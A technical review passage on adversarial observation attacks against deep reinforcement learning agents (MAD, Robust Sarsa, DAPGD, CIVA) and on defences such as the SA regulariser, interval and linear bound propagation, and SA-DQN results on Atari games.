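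Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, doubt that the lack of a best policy under attack matters much in practice. They consider tasks with finitely many actions and assume that no allowed perturbation turns a state into one with a different optimal action. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), introduced this as a "consistency assumption". If it holds, a deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every state even under attack. The same policy is optimal without an attack, so the agent can be robust without giving up any ordinary reward.

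The three-state example violates the condition, since the adversary may swap $S_1$ and $S_2$, which have different best actions. In Pong the condition plausibly holds for most frames, because a shift of one grey level does not move the ball. It can't hold everywhere in a continuous task, because wherever the best action changes from left to right, nearby states on opposite sides of the boundary lie in each other's boxes. Li and colleagues argue that such states are very rare in complex tasks, and close to a boundary the two actions often have nearly the same value.

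Their result weakens the idea that an agent must give up ordinary reward to become robust, but it concerns the exact optimal policy, which a trained network only approximates. The undefended Pong agent that scored 21 without an attack and $-21$ under one was close to optimal on the frames it normally saw, but its errors on nearby frames were enough to lose every point.

### How much value an attack can cost

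If no policy is best everywhere, one can still ask how much a given policy loses. Zhang and colleagues answer with a bound, their Theorem 5:

$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big\}\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha=2R_{\max}\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right).$$

The left side is the largest loss of value from any starting state. The right side is the largest change in the action distribution that an allowed perturbation can cause in any state, multiplied by the constant $\alpha$. This constant depends on the discount factor and on $R_{\max}$, the largest absolute value of any single reward, but not on the policy.

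The proof treats the attacked agent as an unattacked agent with a different policy, $\pi'(\cdot\mid s)=\pi(\cdot\mid\nu^*(s))$. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had already bounded the difference in return between any two policies in terms of the average total variation distance between them, to limit how much an agent can deteriorate in a single training update. Zhang and colleagues replace the average over states with the maximum, which leaves two terms. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the reward the agent loses immediately by taking different actions, and the fraction accounts for later losses, since different actions lead to different states.

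The second term is enormous when the agent looks far ahead. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{0.99}{0.01^2}\right]=2\times9{,}901=19{,}802.$$

The proof also omits the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that Achiam and colleagues include in the first term. Restoring it gives $\alpha=2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 20,000, which makes no substantive difference.

With these rewards no policy can have a value above 100, so no attack can lower the value by more than 100. The bound reaches 100 at a distance of $100/19{,}802\approx0.005$ and gives no information at larger distances. For a bell curve, a distance of 0.005 means that the centre has moved by about 1.3 per cent of the curve's width $\sigma$. In the first section's example, the agent's torque has a width of 0.5 and falls from 1.6 to 1.1 under attack. The centre therefore moves by a full $\sigma$, which gives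 a distance of 0.38, and the bound allows a loss of about 7,600. For a DQN agent, the bound is 19,802 if a perturbation can change the top action in even one state.

A better proof could not shrink the constant by much, because in some tasks even rare mistakes lose a lot of reward. Suppose an agent walks along a cliff edge and earns 1 for every safe step, while a wrong step earns nothing and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that never errs has a value of 100. If an attack gives each step a 0.005 probability of being wrong, the value falls to $0.995/(1-0.99\times0.995)\approx67$. The loss is therefore 33, and the bound of 99 is only three times as large. Because the bound must hold for tasks like this one, it is a poor guide to the loss in tasks where the agent can recover from a mistake.

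*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) gives a tighter bound of the same form by using more knowledge of the task, namely how much the values of different states differ. If all states have about the same value, it matters less which state a wrong action leads to.

The theorem also bounds only the reward lost under attack. In the three-state example, "always stay" has a distance of zero, so it loses nothing, but its value from $S_1$ is still zero. The theorem is a good reason to train an agent whose actions change little within the box, but it does not guarantee that such an agent will earn a useful reward under attack.

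### From the bound to a training penalty

Zhang and colleagues turn the right-hand side of the bound into a penalty, the SA regulariser $\mathcal R$. They add it to the ordinary training loss with a weight $\kappa$:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{ordinary loss}+\kappa\,\mathcal R.$$

The theorem uses the largest change in the agent's actions over all states, but no training run can visit every state. The penalty instead sums the changes over the states in each training batch. This is easier to optimise, but it weakens the link with the theorem. A successful attack can push the agent into states it seldom visited in training, where the penalty has done little to stabilise its actions.

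Zhang and colleagues set the penalty's weight by trial, so it does not come from $\alpha$ either. They chose from values between 0.003 and 1 for PPO, and between 30 and 1,000 for DDPG on most tasks. A larger weight makes the agent's actions steadier but less responsive to real differences between states. If the penalty dominated completely in the three-state example, the agent would have to ignore its observations, and from $S_1$ it could earn no more than about 60.7 even without an adversary.

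**PPO.** The penalty uses the KL divergence in place of total variation. Substituting the inequality $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$ into the theorem gives a loss of at most

$$\sqrt2\,R_{\max}\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\max_{s,\hat s}\sqrt{D_{KL}},$$

the form that appears in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023). Write $\mu(s)$ for the centre of the PPO agent's bell curve and $\Sigma$ for its covariance matrix, which is the same in every state. The KL divergence then depends only on how far the centre moves:

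$$\mathcal R_{PPO}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each change relative to the randomness the agent already has in that action. A torque shift of 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.5 when $\sigma=0.5$ but 12.5 when $\sigma=0.1$, because the two action distributions then hardly overlap.

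Each training step now contains a second optimisation, the inner maximisation over $\hat s$. Plain gradient ascent fails if it starts from the true observation. The quantity in the sum has its minimum, zero, at $\hat s=s$, so the gradient there is zero and the ascent cannot move. Zhang and colleagues avoid this either with convex relaxation, which computes a guaranteed upper bound on the maximum, or with SGLD, which adds random noise to the gradient steps.

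**DDPG.** Total variation is no use for single exact actions, so Zhang and colleagues imagine adding bell-shaped noise of width $\sigma$ to every action. For a small distance $d=\lVert\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\rVert_2$ between the two actions, they obtain a total variation distance of about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,d/\sigma$, and the penalty follows:

$$\mathcal R_{DDPG}=\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac1\sigma\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\rVert_2 .$$

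Training only has to keep the distance between the actions small. It does not have to add noise, because $\sigma$ only rescales the penalty. Strictly, the theorem then covers the agent only if the agent adds the noise when deployed.

The derivation mixes two definitions of total variation. The proof of Theorem 5 uses half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 to 1. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the same scale for SA-MDPs. The DDPG calculation omits the factor of one half, so its distances range from 0 to 2. For an action that moves by one $\sigma$, the DDPG formula gives 0.80. This corresponds to 0.40 on the 0-to-1 scale, where the exact distance is 0.38. The discrepancy doesn't affect training, because halving the penalty and doubling $\kappa$ leaves the total loss unchanged.

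**DQN.** Here the distance jumps from 0 to 1 when the top action changes and is flat everywhere else, so it gives training no gradient to follow. The penalty therefore measures how close the top action comes to losing its place. With $a^*(s)$ as the agent's top action on the true observation,

$$\mathcal R_{DQN}=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*(s)}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\,-c\Big\},$$

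where $c$ is a small positive number. Suppose the agent prefers "left" on the true observation, but the worst false observation gives "left" an estimate of 9.2 and "stay" one of 9.6. The penalty is 0.4, and training raises "left" relative to "stay" until "left" is ahead again. Once "left" leads by more than $c$ on every allowed observation, the penalty stays at $-c$ and has no further influence on the network. This shape, sloped on one side and flat on the other, is called a hinge.

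Like Huang and colleagues' attack, the penalty treats the agent's preferred action as the correct label, whether or not it is a good move. If the agent prefers a bad move in some state, the penalty makes it choose that move more consistently, and only the ordinary loss can correct the mistake.

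## 2020: attacks that change the agent's action as much as possible

Computing the SA regulariser requires searching the box for the false observation that changes the agent's action most. The same search works as an attack on a trained agent. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, together with the Robust Sarsa (RS) attack, which steers the agent toward low-value actions. They wanted attacks that did not rely on the critic learned in training, because PPO has no suitable critic and DDPG's may be poor.

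### The MAD attack

In true state $s$, a MAD attacker presents

$$\nu(s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

Both distributions come from the agent's own network, so the attacker needs the network's weights but no critic, rewards or access to the environment. A minimal-divergence attacker must first choose a harmful target, which requires some estimate of how bad each action is.

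For a PPO agent, the divergence is the expression inside the SA regulariser, $\tfrac12 d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d$, where $d$ is the shift in the bell curve's centre and $\Sigma$ is the curve's covariance matrix. MAD therefore tests a defended agent on the same quantity that its training penalised. For DDPG, the attacker replaces $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix and maximises the plain distance between the two actions.

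The search runs as follows:

1. Start from the true observation.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to the false observation, and add random noise to it.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step, up or down according to the sign of the noisy gradient.
4. Return any coordinate that has left the box to its edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and show the agent the final observation.

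The search needs the noise at the start, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero. The noise can also affect which action the attack produces. In the first section's torque example, lowering the torque from 1.6 to 1.1 gives the same divergence as raising it to 2.1, and the random first step determines which change the search finds. If the task rewards a harder push, raising the torque helps the agent.

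For DQN agents, Zhang and colleagues used PGD with the loss $-\ln\pi(a^*\mid\hat s)$, which Huang and colleagues had introduced in 2017. This loss is a special case of the MAD objective, because the KL divergence reduces to it when the agent puts all its probability on $a^*$ in the true state.

### Large changes and harmful changes

The 2020 theorem states that an attack can reduce the agent's expected return only a little if it can change the agent's actions only a little. But a large change in the actions may not reduce the return at all. Suppose an agent has three actions with $Q$ values of 10, 9 and 0 in the true state, and the attacker can choose among three false observations.

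| Observation | Action probabilities | KL, true to false | KL, false to true | Expected $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 8.7 |
| False, A | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 8.2 |
| False, B | 0.45, 0.2, 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 6.3 |
| False, C | 0.65, 0.349, 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 9.6 |

A MAD attacker picks A, which moves half of the probability from the best action to one that is nearly as good, and the agent loses 0.5. An attacker who steers the agent toward the worst action picks B, which changes the action distribution much less but makes the agent lose 2.4.

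Observation C makes the worst action almost impossible, which helps the agent, yet its divergence is more than twice that of B. If A were outside the box, a MAD attacker would choose C. The KL divergence in this order grows without limit as the probability of a possible action approaches zero, even if the agent is better off without that action. In the other order, B has a larger divergence than C.

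*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls the attack MaxDiff and writes it with the total variation distance or with the KL divergence in this other order, but the attack is otherwise the same. The order makes no difference for bell curves of fixed width, because their divergence is symmetric, but B and C show that it can matter for agents with a short list of actions. The paper also proves that the attack is not always the strongest within the budget.

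### The Robust Sarsa attack

An attacker who wants harmful changes needs $Q$. Zhang and colleagues learn it afresh for the finished agent. They run the agent without an attack and record each transition: the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$, the next state $s'$ and the next action $a'$. The Sarsa algorithm is named after these five items. A correct $Q$ must satisfy $Q(s,a)=r+\gamma Q(s',a')$ on average, so they train a new network to reduce the difference between the two sides, called the temporal-difference error. If the network gives $Q(s,a)=10$ and $Q(s',a')=8$, the reward is 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the right side is 8.92, so training lowers the estimate of 10.

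The full loss adds a second term:

$$L=\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 .$$

Here $B(a_i)$ is a small box around the action. Its half-width grows from zero during training and might be 0.05 for actions scaled between 0 and 1. The second term penalises a network whose estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly. It contains a maximum, which Zhang and colleagues replace with an upper bound from convex relaxation.

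This penalty matters because the attacker follows the gradient of the estimate, and an error in the estimate can trap the search. Suppose the torque agent's true $Q$ falls steadily from 10 at a torque of 1.6 to 7 at 1.1, but the network's estimate has a narrow false dip to 5 at 1.55. The gradient leads the attacker into the dip, where the true $Q$ is only 0.3 lower, and the attacker never reaches the torque of 1.1, where it is 3 lower. Such a dip increases the penalty, so training tends to smooth it out. Too large a $\lambda$ would also flatten the real slope, so Zhang and colleagues train several networks with different values and keep the one whose attack lowers the agent's reward most.

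Once the network is trained, the attacker searches the box for the observation $\hat s$ that minimises $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$, as in the corrected attack on DDPG critics. The attacker still needs the agent's weights for this search, to compute how the observation affects the action.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty by training the network with and without it. For undefended PPO agents, adding it lowered the reward under attack from 2,757 to 779 on Hopper and from 2,225 to 914 on Walker2d. For a DDPG agent balancing an inverted pendulum, the attack without the penalty left the reward at 1,000, the same as with no attack. With the penalty, the reward fell to 92.

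Across eight undefended agents, three PPO and five DDPG, the penalty made the attack clearly stronger on five. It made no real difference on the DDPG agent for Walker2d and weakened the attack on the other two. One of those two was the PPO agent for Humanoid, which scored 716 under the attack without the penalty and 1,036 with it.

The RS attack's network learns from runs without an attack, so even with a perfect $Q$, the attack would share the one-step limitation of the 2017 attacks. MAD does not take the future into account at all. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic.

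### Undefended PPO agents under each attack

In their main test of the new attacks, Zhang and colleagues attacked undefended PPO agents at the usual budgets. The scores are averages over 50 episodes. The hybrid attack in the last column minimises a weighted sum of the RS and MAD losses.

| Task | No attack | Random | $V$-based critic | MAD | RS | RS + MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
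| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

On Humanoid, MAD reduced the agent's reward almost as much as RS did, and the two older attacks didn't reduce it. The agent scored higher under those two attacks than under no attack, probably because it fell early in a few of the unattacked episodes, whose rewards varied far more. On Hopper, MAD cut the reward by about half and RS by about three-quarters.

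The two attacks differ most clearly on Walker2d, where MAD did no better than random noise and RS removed 80 per cent of the reward. Under MAD, the average score dropped by only 150, but the standard deviation rose from 38 to 716. The robot falling early in one or two of 50 otherwise normal episodes would produce figures of about this size. It could evidently tolerate most of the action changes that MAD found, but not the ones that RS found.

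Zhang and colleagues give 884 as the Humanoid agent's reward under the best attack, but this figure is too high, because the Sarsa attack without the smoothness penalty had already reduced the reward to 716.

### When the largest change does the most harm

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* identifies a condition under which an attacker can find the most harmful change without knowing $Q$. The attacker wants to minimise the expected value of the misled action, $\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)Q(s,a)$. Suppose the agent's probabilities follow the softmax of its action values,

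$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/T_s},$$

with some positive temperature $T_s$ in each state. Then $Q(s,a)$ equals $T_s\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ plus a constant, and the attacker can read the ranking of the actions, and the relative gaps between them, from the agent's own probabilities. Minimising the expected value becomes the same as maximising a cross-entropy:

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ -\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\ln\pi(a\mid s).$$

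The paper derives the softmax form for a policy that achieves the highest expected $Q$ while keeping at least a set amount of randomness in each state. A trained agent's policy may come close to this form, but it isn't guaranteed to. In the three-action example, the probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 for actions with values of 10 and 9 correspond to a temperature of about 1.44. At that temperature, the third action, with a value of 0, should have a probability below 0.001, but the agent takes it with probability 0.1.

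The cross-entropy also differs from the quantity that MAD maximises. It equals the KL divergence from the false to the true distribution plus the entropy of the false one, so maximising it favours observations that make the agent's behaviour more random. Raising the third action's value to about 7.4 makes the example satisfy the softmax condition exactly. The agent then loses 0.50 under observation A and 0.55 under B. The cross-entropy is 1.24 for A and 1.28 for B, so an attacker maximising it correctly selects B, while a MAD attacker still selects A.

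For bell curves of fixed width, however, the two objectives agree. The entropy is the same for every observation and the divergence is the same in both orders, so the observation with the largest MAD objective also has the largest cross-entropy. Under the softmax condition, MAD would therefore be the most harmful one-step attack on a PPO control agent. But because the logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, that condition requires the value of an action to fall off equally fast on both sides of the agent's preferred torque. With several joints, the relative harm from an error in each joint would also have to match the curve's widths, which are the same in every state. A walking robot is unlikely to meet this requirement, since an error at the knee matters more when the leg is carrying weight.

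The Walker2d scores are consistent with this doubt. If the condition held and MAD found the largest change, RS should not have done so much better than MAD, because RS also optimises one step at a time. Another possible explanation is that the MAD search stopped at a poor local maximum.

The paper's own experiments used PPO agents on three Atari games, with a budget of four grey levels and seven PGD steps. They compared the cross-entropy attack with two others. One makes the agent's best action less likely, as Huang and colleagues had done, and the other steers the agent toward the worst action. Without $Q$ to identify the worst action, the experiments used the agent's least probable one. Each score for the undefended agents is an average over 2,500 episodes.

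| Game | No attack | Away from best action | Cross-entropy | Toward worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 99.4 | 11.2 | −5.7 | −8.9 |
| Space Invaders | 2,836 | 133 | 63 | 68 |
| Carnival | 4,387 | 766 | 542 | 524 |

The cross-entropy attack did slightly more harm than the worst-action attack on Space Invaders and slightly less on the other two games. Both did more harm than the attack that only pushes the agent away from its best action. MAD is effectively that weaker attack when the agent assigns nearly all the probability to one action.

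### Refinements in 2025 and 2026

One way to modify MAD is to measure the difference between the distributions in another way. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, propose distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD), which maximises the Bhattacharyya distance,

$$D_B(P,Q)=-\ln\sum_a\sqrt{P(a)\,Q(a)},$$

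with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. The distance is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. Duan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks computed their loss from a single sampled action and so missed the rest of the distribution. They include the 2020 work in this criticism, although MAD already compares whole distributions.

They attacked TRPO agents that steer a simulated racing car in three tasks, with a budget of 0.1 and either 50 or 100 search steps. Of the eight attacks they compared, DAPGD lowered the reward most on every task. They report that its reward drop was on average 18.67 per cent larger than the next-best attack's. Most of this advantage comes from Button, a task where the car must reach a series of buttons. DAPGD reduced the reward there from 9.1 to 5.4, while the next-best attack reduced it to 6.5, so DAPGD's drop was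 about 45 per cent larger. On the other two tasks its drop was about 6.5 and 4.8 per cent larger.

Duan and colleagues did not compare DAPGD with MAD. The closest they came was a separate test on Button, where they ran DAPGD with other measures, including the KL divergence, and found the Bhattacharyya version strongest at every number of steps. This result is puzzling for the usual kind of control agent, whose actions follow a bell curve with the same width $\sigma$ for every observation. When the centres of two such curves are $d$ apart, the Bhattacharyya distance is $d^2/(8\sigma^2)$, a quarter of the KL divergence. DAPGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the two versions would take identical steps from the same starting point. The choice of measure can make a real difference only if the width also changes with the observation.

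In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both MAD and DAPGD on DreamerV3, a different kind of agent that learns a model of its environment from video frames. DreamerV3 acts on a running internal summary of the frames so far, so a single false frame may have little influence. For their own attack, the critic-induced value-subspace attack (CIVA), they first compute perturbations to 600 frames that lower the value estimated by the agent's critic. They then extract the 32 directions in the 12,288-dimensional pixel space that account for most of the variation in those perturbations. During the attack, they search only these directions and average each new perturbation with the previous one so that the pattern changes slowly.

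The test used a walking task, Pong and the survival game Crafter, with a budget of 24/255, 24 times the standard budget for Atari. Each cell below gives the average reward over five episodes and, in brackets, the average KL divergence between the agent's action distributions on the true and false frames.

| Task | No attack | MAD | DAPGD | CIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 952 | 935 (0.75) | 773 (0.78) | 704 (1.13) |
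| Pong | 21 | 7 (0.16) | 19 (0.08) | 3 (0.18) |
| Crafter | 10.1 | 8.1 (1.84) | 9.1 (1.96) | 7.1 (0.33) |

CIVA did the most harm of the three attacks on every task. Its advantage came from combining the critic with the directions extracted from it, not from the critic alone. On the walking task, a version that lowered the critic's estimate by searching all the pixels left the reward at 832, which did more harm than MAD but less than DAPGD. Restricting the search to 32 random directions left the reward at 887. The slow averaging makes the perturbation harder to notice but did not add to the damage, since the reward without it was 697.

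This attack uses the critic's estimate of $V$ on the false frame, the criterion that Zhang and colleagues had rejected for PPO. It may work better on DreamerV3 because a false frame also changes the internal summary that the agent uses to choose its later actions.

MAD's weak result on the walking task may be due more to its search procedure than to its objective. Of the six attacks Wang and colleagues tested, MAD produced the smallest KL divergence, although it is designed to maximise that divergence. Their published procedure for MAD starts from the true frame and adds no noise, so the first gradient is zero. The same is true of their version of DAPGD, whereas Duan and colleagues start theirs from a slightly randomised observation.

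On Crafter, MAD and DAPGD changed the agent's action distribution far more than CIVA did, so a failed search cannot explain why they did less harm. Of the six attacks on that game, none did more harm than one with a smaller divergence. The two with the smallest divergences, CIVA and a single fixed pattern added to every frame, did the most. The differences are only one or two points, over five episodes per attack, but on Pong the two attacks with the largest divergences did the most harm.

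## Defence by convex relaxation: bounding what a network can output

Each training step with the SA regulariser needs an estimate of the largest change in action within the box. A gradient search can miss this maximum, in which case the agent trains against a perturbation weaker than the worst one. Convex relaxation instead gives an upper bound on the change. It computes a range guaranteed to contain the network's output for every observation in the box, though the range may be wider than necessary.

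### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), pushes the box through the network one layer at a time. Suppose each input $x_j$ to a layer lies within $r_j$ of a centre $c_j$. A linear layer computes $z_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j+b_i$, so

$$\Big|z_i-\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}c_j+b_i\Big)\Big|\le\sum_j|W_{ij}|\,r_j .$$

The usual non-linear unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. Its output never decreases as its input rises, so an input between $l$ and $u$ gives an output between $\max(0,l)$ and $\max(0,u)$. Repeating these two steps up to the last layer gives a range for the network's output.

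Consider an agent that observes a single number $s$ and computes its average action $\mu$ as

$$z=2s-1,\qquad \mu=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z).$$

The true state is 0.5 and the budget is 0.1.

1. The observation lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Both $z$ and $-z$ therefore lie between $-0.2$ and 0.2.
3. Each ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.2.
4. Their sum lies between 0 and 0.4.

The true range is only 0 to 0.2. The two units receive $z$ and $-z$, so they can't both be positive, and their sum is $|z|$. IBP loses this connection because it keeps a separate range for each unit. In a deep network, the resulting imprecision can accumulate from layer to layer.

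### Linear bounds

CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), keeps such connections by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. If $l\ge0$, the ReLU simply passes $z$ on, and if $u\le0$ it outputs zero, so both cases are exact. When the range straddles zero,

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

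The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line is a free choice.

This replacement is a convex relaxation. The graph of a ReLU is a bent line, which is not convex because a straight segment between points on its two arms leaves the line. The region between the bounding lines is convex and contains the graph. Maximising the output over this larger region is easier, and the result can't be lower than the true maximum.

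In the example, $l=-0.2$ and $u=0.2$, so the upper lines are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le0.5z+0.1,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)\le-0.5z+0.1 .$$

Adding them cancels $z$ and leaves $\mu\le0.2$. The $z$ terms also cancel for lower lines with equal slopes, leaving $\mu\ge0$. The linear bounds therefore give exactly the true range, 0 to 0.2.

For a deeper network, the calculation runs backwards from the output:

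1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units.
2. To get an upper bound, replace each unit that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. The result is a linear function of the layer before. Repeat until it is a linear function of the observation.
4. Its maximum over the box is its value at the true observation plus $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its weights' absolute values, as in the FGSM torque example.

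The lines in step 2 require $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit. IBP computes them with little computation. Running the backward calculation separately for each hidden layer gives tighter values but takes more computation.

Linear bounds are not always exact. If the true state is 0.55, then $z$ lies between $-0.1$ and 0.3 and the true output lies between 0 and 0.3. The upper lines again give 0.3. But a common rule sets $\alpha$ to 1 when $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which gives a lower bound of $-0.1$. IBP gives a tighter lower bound of 0.

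### An upper bound as a training penalty

For a PPO agent, the SA penalty depends on the squared change in the average action, divided by the action's variance. In the example, $\mu$ is 0 at the true state and can rise to 0.2. With a variance of 0.04, the squared-change penalty is $0.2^2/0.04=1$. Linear bounds give the same value, but intervals allow a change of 0.4 and give a penalty of 4. (The KL divergence is half of each figure.)

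The true penalty $\mathcal R$ never exceeds its upper bound $\overline{\mathcal R}$, whatever the network's weights are, so training that lowers $\overline{\mathcal R}$ to 0.5 guarantees that $\mathcal R$ is at most 0.5. A gradient search gives a value at or below $\mathcal R$, so $\mathcal R$ may still be above 0.5 when training lowers that value to 0.5. Minimising $\overline{\mathcal R}$ limits $\mathcal R$ but may not minimise it, because the two can have their minima at different weights. Zhang and colleagues write that minimising the upper bound guarantees that the original objective is minimised too, which is not strictly correct.

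A loose bound can reduce the agent's ordinary reward. Suppose training can multiply the example network's output by a factor $k$, and the ordinary loss is $(k-1)^2$, which is lowest at $k=1$. With penalty weight $\kappa=0.25$, the true penalty gives a total loss of $(k-1)^2+0.25k^2$, which is lowest at $k=0.8$. The interval penalty is four times as large and moves the minimum to $k=0.5$. The agent becomes much less responsive because the bound overestimates the danger. Dividing $\kappa$ by 4 would correct the error here, but looseness varies between states and networks, so no single $\kappa$ corrects it everywhere.

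Training with plain interval bounds can severely reduce an agent's performance. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained SA-DQN agents this way. The Pong agent still scored 21 under attack at the usual budget, but the BankHeist agent scored zero even without an attack.

Training also tends to tighten the bounds. The penalty is higher for a network whose units cancel in ways that the bounds miss, so training favours networks that are easy to bound. As a result, even a crude bounding method can often prove something about an agent trained this way.

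### Training schedules and running time

Zhang and colleagues computed their bounds with auto_LiRPA, a software library introduced in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis on General Computational Graphs* (2020). The library derives the bounds automatically from a network and a set of allowed inputs. Each bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce it.

They combined IBP with the backward calculation, and mixed the resulting bounds with plain IBP bounds during training. Plain IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. They did not use it alone because earlier work had found such training unstable. The combined method is a few times slower than a forward pass.

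Training does not start with the full budget. At $\varepsilon=0$ the box is a single point and the bounds are exact, and as $\varepsilon$ grows the bounds widen. The agents trained on the following schedules, in millions of steps:

| Agent | Penalty off | Budget rising | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, Hopper and Walker2d | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| SA-PPO, Humanoid | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| SA-DDPG | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
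| SA-DQN | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

The penalty weight $\kappa$ for SA-DQN was chosen from 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. An undefended DQN agent took about 15 hours to train on one graphics card. SA-DQN took about 40 hours when a PGD search computed the penalty and about 50 hours with convex relaxation. The extra computation matters less in robot control, where the networks are small and simulating the robot takes much of the time.

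### SA-DQN on four Atari games

The main test of convex relaxation for DQN used Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. The agents saw one frame at a time instead of the usual four, so each observation had 7,056 numbers. The budget was 1/255 and the attack was PGD.

Each cell below gives the average score without an attack, then the average score under ten-step PGD. The undefended agent's RoadRunner scores come from Oikarinen and colleagues, who re-tested the released agent over 20 runs. The other averages for DQN and SA-DQN cover 50 episodes.

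| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | 21 / −21 | 34.0 / 0 | 1,308 / 56 | 43,390 / 0 |
| DQN, half of frames attacked in training | 10.1 / −21 | 25.4 / 0 | 1,126 / 9 | 22,944 / 14 |
| Imitation learning (four-step PGD) | 19.7 / 18.1 | 32.9 / 32.5 | 239 / 191 | 12,107 / 5,753 |
| SA-DQN, PGD | 21 / 21 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 34,032 / 20,402 |
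| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 21 / 21 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 44,638 / 44,732 |

The convex agents lost essentially nothing under attack. Zhang and colleagues then attacked them with 50 steps of PGD, and the agents scored 21, 30, 1,235 and 44,678. This longer attack was only a modestly stronger test. The step size is usually $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so more steps make the search finer without extending its range.

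The SA-DQN agents trained with PGD kept their full score only on Pong. They lost 40 per cent of their reward on RoadRunner, 30 per cent on Freeway and 19 per cent on BankHeist. The two versions differ even more in their action certification rates:

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, PGD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.475 |

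On Freeway, where the agent scores by crossing a busy road, convex training achieved a perfect certificate but lowered the ordinary score by about 12 per cent, from 34 to 30, while PGD training left it at 33.9. On RoadRunner, the PGD version lost ordinary reward instead, so convex relaxation does not always reduce performance more than PGD training does.

An agent that barely uses its observations can also have a perfect certification rate. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a Freeway agent with one of their alternative losses, and it had a certification rate of 1.000 and a score of 21.75 without an attack. Its score was the same at budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255, as one would expect if it ignored the traffic.

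### From certified actions to a certified return

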